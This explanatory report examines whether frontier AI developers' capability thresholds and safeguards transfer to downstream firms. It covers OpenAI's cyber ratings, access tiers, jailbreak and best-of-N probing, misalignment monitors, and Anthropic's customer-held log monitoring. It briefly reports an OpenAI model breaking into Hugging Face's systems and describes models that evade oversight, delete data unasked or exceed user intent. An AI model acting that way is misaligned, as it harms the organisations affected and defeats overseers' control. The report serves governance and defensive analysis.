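# Can capability thresholds designed by frontier developers transfer to downstream deployers?

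## What a capability threshold says, and who reuses the model

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. Frontier developers, the firms that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, publish these thresholds in their policies on severe risk. The short list of abilities usually includes helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, helping someone carry out large cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The developer tests new models against the list before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has promised to have protections ready, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, limits on who may use the model, and tighter security around the files that contain it.

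*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA. Developers first published these policies voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained when it released its own.

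Developers write these policies for their own releases, but most firms that deploy an AI model did not train it. They rent it from the developer or a cloud company, or download it, and may then retrain it, give it tools or build a product around it. How much of a threshold still applies to their use of the model depends on what the threshold consists of.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, issued on 15 April 2025, defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

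| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what unlimited use of 2021 tools would give, and so enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It may do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. |
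| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US health authorities' most dangerous class. Alternatively, once connected to equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human step. | With tools, the model finds unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working attacks on them without human help. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. |

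The framework has a third area, AI self-improvement, which matters less for firms that only use a model. In biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model outside the company, along with security controls that protect the model from theft. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully during large-scale use inside OpenAI. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

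OpenAI's thresholds aim to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability this closely only if the ability has a plausible causal path to such harm, can be measured, enables an outcome that people could not have achieved with existing tools such as those of 2021, and risks damage that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Persuasion failed these tests, and OpenAI moved it to other policies. A rating below High therefore does not show that a model is safe in general. A model could be very good at fraud, or give reckless medical advice, without coming near either threshold.

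### The four parts of a threshold

The High biology threshold has four parts: a capability finding, a threat model, the safeguards that the finding triggers, and the authority to act on it.

The capability finding is the claim that the model gives a novice this much help. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. The biology tests cover the stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. The testers try to draw out everything a determined attacker could, which is called elicitation. They use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds they have (a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps). If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can also have experts try to provoke dangerous behavior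 or have outside evaluators run laboratory studies.

Even then, OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later, because elicitation techniques keep improving. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet its legal obligations, says that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. A High label may therefore mean either that OpenAI showed the model has the capability or that it could not rule the capability out, and another firm would need the test report to know which.

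A threat model describes who could cause which harm with the model, by what route, and compared with what baseline. In the High biology definition, the actor is a novice, the harm is an increase in terror attacks by non-state groups using known biological or chemical agents, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that makes a trained virologist somewhat faster does not by itself meet this definition, and one that helps an expert toward a new pathogen falls under Critical. Help that every chatbot now gives still counts, because the baseline is a world without those chatbots.

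For the safeguards, OpenAI wants evidence for at least one of several claims about each plausible route to harm. One is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). Another is that monitoring will catch an abuser before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A third is that the people with access will not misuse the model, for example because OpenAI has checked their identity and given the stronger abilities only to trusted customers. Refusals are partly a property of the model, so they can transfer with it to another deployer. Monitoring and identity checks continue only as long as some organization's staff and servers perform them on particular accounts.

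OpenAI may also lower the level of protection it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

A few people within OpenAI hold the authority to decide. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

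OpenAI's framework covers some kinds of reuse. OpenAI reassesses an existing model when it changes how it offers the model so significantly that the old reports no longer fit, for example by enabling fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset) or releasing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It also assesses agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do. When OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model from a parent below the High threshold, it ordinarily expects no extra safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. But these are all choices OpenAI makes about its own deployments, and the framework contains no procedure for customers to rate what they have built.

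### Google's and Anthropic's versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels instead of High and Critical. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest of the four versions listed on Google DeepMind's safety page. Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the level at the minimum capabilities a model would need for them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale". The cybersecurity level has the same form but covers harm from high-impact cyberattacks. Google measures added harm relative to a world without generative AI, and gives no number for "severe".

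Google's definition is harder for an outsider to use than OpenAI's. To check whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology, an outsider would need to know what novices can do with and without the model. To check Google's level, they would also need an estimate of the resulting harm, in scenarios that Google does not describe in the framework. When a model reaches the level, Google's staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body, which Google does not name, must accept the safety case before general release.

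Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, in the April 2026 revision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post updated that month, that the tier is meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. The tracked level for weapons covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A model reaches another level, for stealth and situational awareness, when it understands its own circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. Google assesses the remaining risk of models at these levels but does not require a safety case. It has no tracked level for cybersecurity, although smaller cyberattacks are surely among the more likely harms that an ordinary business customer would face.

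Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is close to OpenAI's High threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and also deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier. The other two thresholds cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research.

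None of the four is about cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyber offense in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for the California law and similar rules. A customer who read only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), with exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which gives Anthropic at least some view of downstream use.

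The three companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's without anyone having made a mistake. The thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its policy, issued in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite, and by July it had issued four more revisions. One changed the novel-weapons threshold, and two changed the wording of the threshold for automated research. A firm that relies on a developer's rating has to know which version the developer applied.

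### Two harm bars at one company

Even two documents from the same developer can set thresholds for harms of different sizes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as a systemic risk any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a bar tens of times higher in lives and hundreds of times higher in money.

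OpenAI explains the gap by saying that it wrote the governance framework to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that it keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, with definitions that may differ. Oddly, the capability descriptions barely change. The governance framework sorts models into tiers, and its biology wording for Tiers 2 and 3 repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording for High and Critical almost exactly. The two documents therefore use nearly the same sentence about novices and known threats, but differ greatly on how severe the resulting harm would be.

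Suppose someone with a basic technical background used a model to make a known toxin and killed sixty people. OpenAI has to plan for this kind of event under the governance framework, although it falls far below severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. The High label identifies an ability, but a company that has bought access to the model still has to decide how large a harm its own precautions should be able to stop. A hospital or a water utility would presumably want to stop much smaller harms than either document describes.

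Anthropic similarly uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats as an example, and leaves the numbers in statutes to its compliance documents.

### From the developer to the user

Several firms may stand between the people who rated a model and the person typing into it. The upstream developer trains the original model, tests it and assigns the rating. A cloud host may run the model on its own servers and sell access; Amazon and Microsoft both do this with other companies' models. A downstream modifier changes the model itself, usually by further training. A downstream deployer puts the model to use in its own product or operations, modified or not. At the end is the user, who may be an employee, a customer or a member of the public. (The EU AI Act has legal definitions of its own for some of these roles.)

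Real chains are often shorter, and one firm can hold several roles. A software company might fine-tune a model and sell the result as a product, which makes it both modifier and deployer. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the original developer may not know the company exists.

Once others modify and deploy a model, nobody has as full a picture as the developer's safety panel had, or at least tried to have, when it made the original decision. The developer has the test results and the reasoning behind the threat model, but may never learn what the product is for. The modifier knows what data went into the further training. The deployer knows its users and how a mistake would harm them, but probably employs nobody who could test the model for biological weapons capabilities.

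Reuse takes four main forms, and each strains a threshold in a different place.

- With API access, the other firm's software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's or host's servers. The model is the one the developer tested, and the developer can attach conditions to the customer's account. What changes is who the users are and who is watching them.
- With fine-tuning, the model itself changes, so the original test result describes its parent. The further training may also weaken the refusals. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for guarding weights closely: whoever can modify them may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model.
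- In an agent, the model may be exactly as the developer left it, while a new scaffold lets it browse, run code or place orders. The developer tested with the best scaffolds it had at the time, which may not resemble what the customer built a year later.
- A narrow product, such as an assistant for insurance claims or laboratory records, offers the model for one purpose. The underlying ability may all still be there behind the product's instructions. The likely users and the likely harms, though, can be quite unlike those in the developer's threat model.

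These forms combine freely, and a coding assistant may well be a fine-tuned model inside an agent inside a narrow product.

Any such case requires checking which of the threshold's four parts transfer. A part transfers if it stays true, and someone can still act on it, when another firm reuses the model. A High finding may remain true of a model behind an API while the customer has no test report and doesn't know how to respond. Another customer may have full power to shut its product down but no evidence for deciding when to do so. An assessor therefore has to check whether the developer's test results still apply to the system now running, and whether the people and harms in the threat model are the ones relevant to this product. The assessor also has to find out who operates each safeguard day to day, and whether whoever can withdraw the model would learn that they should.

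## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings and its API customers

A threshold should be most likely to transfer to a firm that uses the tested model unchanged through an API. Cybersecurity is a good test because OpenAI now offers customers models at both High and Critical. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for API customers, classifies two specialist security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released widely on 3 September 2026, is also Critical.

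### How a Critical model reached the market

GPT-5.6 Cyber is a version of an earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, further trained on tasks such as finding unknown software flaws and building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). OpenAI had already rated Sol High for cybersecurity. It tested Cyber separately and found that the training had improved it on some tasks, but not enough to reach Critical, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published at the launch on 10 August.

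On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then still in development. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Much of the evidence came from long attacks on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attack on a widely used browser, for which Astra had the source code and up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack after 29 hours. When the experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's defenses, they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the defenses of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

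An outside tester, the security company Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical definition refers to hardened systems, so the rating required some judgment.

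OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt at this point until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already noted the gap. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra statement, OpenAI was still working on its planned revision of the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

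OpenAI then paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still waiting for stronger security and that its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August and released Astra six days later.

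OpenAI's case for releasing the model depends on reading the word "until" in its rule to mean that a halt is no longer required once adequate safeguards exist. The company said the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without authorization. It strengthened its protections against both and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then approved the launch.

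There is some evidence that the safeguards improved. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for Sol. The order of events is harder to defend, because the rule seems to require a standard first and a check against it afterwards, and OpenAI appears to have worked out both within a few weeks, for a model it was already preparing to release. A Critical rating no longer makes a model unavailable to customers, but OpenAI attaches more conditions to its use.

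### From a suspicious request to a lost account

OpenAI applies extra automated checks to API models at either level. They work roughly as follows.

1. The customer's software sends a request. It can include a safety_identifier, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, its general guide to enforcement. It suggests hashing the user's email address or account number, which turns it into a scrambled string, so that the customer passes on no personal information.
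2. Automated systems screen the traffic for signs of misuse. With Astra, this includes detectors that read the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs another check. A user whose request passes may notice only a delay.
3. If suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Further requests return an error with the code cyber_policy. The guide gives no figures for the thresholds.
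4. If the customer sends no identifiers, the whole organization may lose access. If it sends a unique one for each user, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.
5. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs it does not store. A single suspicious request can therefore produce the cyber_policy error, sometimes in the middle of an answer, so the customer's software has to handle incomplete replies. OpenAI can still cut off the user's or the organization's access after repeated suspicious activity.

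OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating these systems and that they will occasionally flag legitimate security work. It expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. The portion may be larger for a security firm, because its work consists largely of questions an attacker might also ask.

Astra's customers are also subject to a separate monitor for misalignment, meaning harmful or unauthorized conduct by the model itself. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for behavior such as deleting data without being asked. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can sometimes review what happened and resume, but a conversation stopped through the API cannot be resumed. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

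Two firms can use the same model, with the same Critical rating, and get different protection from this monitor depending on how they connect to the model. OpenAI does not run the monitor on its older Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. It does run the monitor on the newer Responses interface, but the monitor cannot automatically pause a conversation if the customer sends each request without a lasting link to the previous one, although it can still raise an alert.

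### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

A model's rating describes what it can do, but most customers can't use all of those capabilities because the model refuses some requests. OpenAI relaxes these refusals for vetted customers through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in its Daybreak line of security products. The program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research and authorized attacks on a client's systems. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue.

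The tiers apply differently to different models. OpenAI's rules in late November 2026 were these:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
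| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

These settings greatly affect how often a model completes cybersecurity requests. When Astra was released, OpenAI tested it on requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Blue made little difference on a harder set of requests, which included bypassing logins and chaining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of these without Blue and 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which customers can get only through Red, completed 95%.

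A model's rating does not determine who may use it. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, yet it released Astra broadly and requires special approval for GPT-6 Cyber. This is probably because Astra, in its standard form, refuses most of the cybersecurity tasks that make a Critical rating worrying.

OpenAI ties each approval to a particular person or organization, API project and model. This makes sense because OpenAI decides whom to trust by reviewing who the applicants are, what they intend to do and what risks that carries. If an approved firm passed its access on to its own customers, OpenAI would be relaxing refusals for people it had never checked. Narrow approvals also limit the damage from stolen accounts and from work outside the approved scope, both of which the system card lists among the dangers posed by trusted users.

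An owner of the organization has to turn Daybreak on for a named project, which must serve internal work only. The project's software must then request the right tier, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must also come from an approved network address. No contract or purchase guarantees approval. Even a firm that rents the models through Amazon's cloud service needs OpenAI's consent, so OpenAI still decides who gets the stronger abilities when another company runs the servers.

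### One suspicious user among 500

A start-up that sells an AI security assistant to other companies cannot use an ordinary Daybreak approval to serve them, because OpenAI forbids approved firms to extend access to outside users or build that access into products for customers. The start-up could apply to a separate partner program. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI describes how approved partners may put its cyber models into security products and managed services. Otherwise, the start-up can apply for Daybreak for its own staff and build the product on a model with standard safeguards.

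Suppose it builds on Astra, and one of the 500 users starts sending requests that look like preparations for a break-in.

If the start-up sends no identifiers, OpenAI receives all 500 people's requests as one organization's traffic. Once the suspicious activity passes the threshold, OpenAI may revoke the organization's access, which would cut off the person responsible and 499 others who did nothing wrong. Over a full seven days, those 499 people would lose 3,493 user-days of service. The start-up can appeal, but it would first want to know what happened, and it has to work that out from its own logs, if it kept any.

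If the start-up does send identifiers, OpenAI can trace the suspicious requests to a single one. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may cut off that user and leave the others alone. The start-up can have these warnings sent straight to its support team, which looks up the account behind the identifier. If the user turns out to be a penetration tester, someone paid to attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, and has a signed contract from the client, the start-up can show OpenAI that contract when it appeals.

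The identifiers matter more as a product gains users. Suppose each user has a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting off the monitor in a given month, through misconduct or a false alarm, independently of the other users. The chance that at least one of the 500 sets it off that month is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If one such event cuts off an organization that sends no identifiers, the start-up should expect an outage every few months. With identifiers, each user mainly faces their own monthly risk of 0.1%.

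The codes work only if the start-up gives each user a stable one, because a persistent abuser who got a new code at every login would look like many different people. The start-up also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI warns in its general guide that the whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations. In biology and chemistry, the areas where OpenAI says it currently restricts codes, it may block a code completely and says it cannot currently unblock one.

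OpenAI continues to run the safeguard, so it transfers to the start-up's product. But OpenAI can apply it to the right person only if the start-up has written code to tell users apart. The start-up can also close accounts itself, but it cannot overrule OpenAI's decision to cut someone off.

### What OpenAI leaves to the customer

None of this determines what the start-up's product can do once the model has answered. OpenAI tells customers that Trusted Access governs their access to models but does not configure their tools, their environment or the scope of their engagement (the systems they have permission to test). Customers have to set these up themselves.

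OpenAI advises customers whose products can take sensitive actions to review every tool call (a request by the model to run a command or use another program) before it runs. They should compare each call with the approved scope, deny anything unauthorized, and hold doubtful or high-risk changes for a person to approve. If the reviewer is unavailable, no call should run. OpenAI also advises these customers to restrict which files and networks the model can reach and to keep audit logs.

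Codex's built-in protections include a sandbox (a closed-off environment) where it can run commands and an automatic reviewer that can check actions needing wider permissions. These protections are separate from the API's cybersecurity checks, so a firm that builds an agent on the API has to provide its own.

Suppose the start-up's agent is testing a client's network under a contract that covers twenty servers. A twenty-first server on the same network belongs to the client's payroll provider. A command aimed at that server may look exactly like a permitted one. OpenAI has never seen the contract, so only the start-up is in a position to stop the command.

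Approval from a vendor cannot replace the customer's own controls. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not make the company ready to use the model. Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, argues that because these models act as agents inside the customer's environment, the customer needs to see what they are doing and divide its network so that a mistake cannot spread. Enforcement, he says, happens in the customer's infrastructure and "not in the model" (reported by Poireault, 2026, in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*).

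OpenAI's own experience supports Goller. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Few organizations could have known those models better, yet OpenAI still had to respond with stronger isolation, tighter network controls, and more monitoring and alignment training. Its misalignment monitor is also not meant to be the only safeguard. The monitor runs alongside the agent's work instead of approving each step in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

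But the start-up also can't see what its users do elsewhere. An attacker could ask one company's assistant to explain a flaw, use a second company's product to write code that exploits it, and test the result through a third. Each request might look like routine security work to the company that received it. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this pattern of combining individually permissible steps across accounts and products. If all three companies build on OpenAI's models, only OpenAI has a chance of noticing it. When a jailbreak appears at one customer, OpenAI can also strengthen the protections for all of them, which no customer could do.

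So the start-up would be unwise to treat its own controls as a substitute for OpenAI's monitoring. It is less clear how well OpenAI can connect such pieces. If the three companies make their identifiers from internal account numbers, the same person will appear under three unrelated codes, and OpenAI would have to link them by other signs, such as similar requests. If the attacker carries out one of the steps with another developer's model, OpenAI will not see that step.

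## Misuse monitoring that the customer holds and staffs

If someone spreads an attack over many small requests, only a party that keeps those requests can see the pattern. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps none of them. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that it could no longer offer this arrangement for its strongest models. Less than three months later, after objections from banks and other regulated firms, it announced a system that gives customers part of the monitoring work.

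### Thirty days of logs

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic designated two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as "Covered Models". Fable 5 is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* defines the category as models whose abilities, in areas such as cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The page ties the designation to "capability thresholds" but does not name them, so customers cannot predict from it which model will be designated next.

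The designation triggers a safeguard under which Anthropic, by default, keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them longer. The rule applies on every platform that offers the model, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a firm could not avoid it by using the model through another provider.

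*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, gives the company's reason. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and a system that analyzes each exchange and immediately deletes it cannot connect them. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Each attempt looks like a single refused question, and a reviewer needs a log to see that the same person has been asking it all day. Similarly, an intruder using an employee's stolen access key may send requests that look ordinary individually but, taken together over two weeks, look nothing like that employee's work.

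There is evidence that attackers work this way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation, reported by Anthropic in September, that targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This supports keeping some record but doesn't show how long to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued that detection requires 30 days specifically. If an attacker took one step every five weeks, a 30-day log would never contain two steps at once.

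### Why regulated firms objected

The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. Customers could not opt out of it for traffic they sent to the new models, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, and could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

Anthropic says most of these firms understood the security argument. They already monitor employees for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. Their problem was with Anthropic holding the data. When a bank lets another company store its sensitive data, it has to notify its customers, update contracts and satisfy its internal rules on storage and audits.

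They also objected to outsiders reading the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that under the June rule, Anthropic could flag content and keep it for up to two years, and reviewers it approved could read that content through a logged process. But a law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports. Rules tightly restrict who may see this information, and the firms already have trained staff with permission to see it.

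The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not a regulated firm, also objected. It tests AI models on questions it keeps private, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

In an August risk report, Anthropic said it expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless competitors adopted the same one, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models. Competition probably added pressure on Anthropic to change course, but security chiefs from eight large financial institutions had by then spent months helping it design an alternative.

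### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced that alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It stores the customer's prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who may open them and keep an audit log of who has done so.

An automated system then reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen or leaked credentials. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. When the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or through an API. (This is a report of an incident, unlike the safety cases that Google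 writes to justify releasing a model.)

The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so an investigator has to open the company's own logs to see what somebody typed. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review the conversations. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said of the arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

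The system still has to decrypt the conversations to scan them, wherever they are stored. A promise that no employee can read them is therefore weaker than a promise that no software can. As of early September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

### A safeguard with a gap in it

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in late November. According to Pogorelec, it is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's platform is still to come. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic does not guarantee acceptance. In Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. The cloud provider is then an intermediary between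 the developer that designed the detection and the customer that gets the alert.

Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention, which it calls a temporary arrangement to smooth the transition. The option was still open in late November and covered Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had designated as Covered only that month.

Anthropic said in June that these models needed monitoring across requests, which is hard to reconcile with letting some customers use them without it from September. The risk is partly mitigated because the option covers a customer's own internal applications, with exceptions for certain products on terms that Anthropic agrees to, so in most cases the users are employees whom the customer knows. Anthropic's real-time classifiers also still check every request. But neither measure does much to stop someone using a stolen employee credential,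 which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping logs.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the August post that previewed Private Safety Processing, starts from the same problem. It says that harmful intentions may become clear only across several interactions, but that mandatory retention conflicts with many customers' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. The resulting system resembles Anthropic's, except that OpenAI itself receives a limited alert.

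| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | The customer's cloud account | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers in a variant called Private Retention |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer; OpenAI says its staff have no copy |
| What the system looks for | Offensive cyber or biological work, stolen credentials, agents exceeding their users' intentions | Repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, threats posing as research, agents that continue after an order to stop |
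| Who receives the alert | The customer | The customer receives the full alert; OpenAI receives its category and severity |
| Who reviews the content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | A documented option for API customers with OpenAI's approval |

OpenAI can use its limited alert to decide whether to take enforcement action, such as suspending API access, as it does with other customers. A customer that disagrees can check its own records and choose what to show OpenAI in an appeal. All of OpenAI's arrangements have one exception to the privacy promise. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

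Before Anthropic announced its new system, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Gogia added that zero retention moves the burden of forensic work but doesn't remove it, as CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports. Anthropic has since shifted more of this work to the customer than OpenAI has, because its flags go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

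### What it takes to judge an alert

Under both systems, the developer decides what counts as dangerous and builds the detector, and the customer has to investigate the alerts. How well this works depends on the kind of alert.

Customers are well placed to judge an alert about stolen credentials. Their security team can ask the employee whether they made the requests, check the login records and cancel the key within minutes. Anthropic could do little of this from outside. Customers are also well placed to judge many cyberattack alerts, because their own files show whether they ordered a test of the server under attack.

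A biological alert can be much harder to review. A reviewer at a bank needs no scientific training to see that almost any sustained work on a dangerous pathogen is suspicious, but at a vaccine maker such work may be routine. The reviewer there has to know which organism and which step the requests concern, and whether the answers gave the person something they could not easily have found elsewhere.

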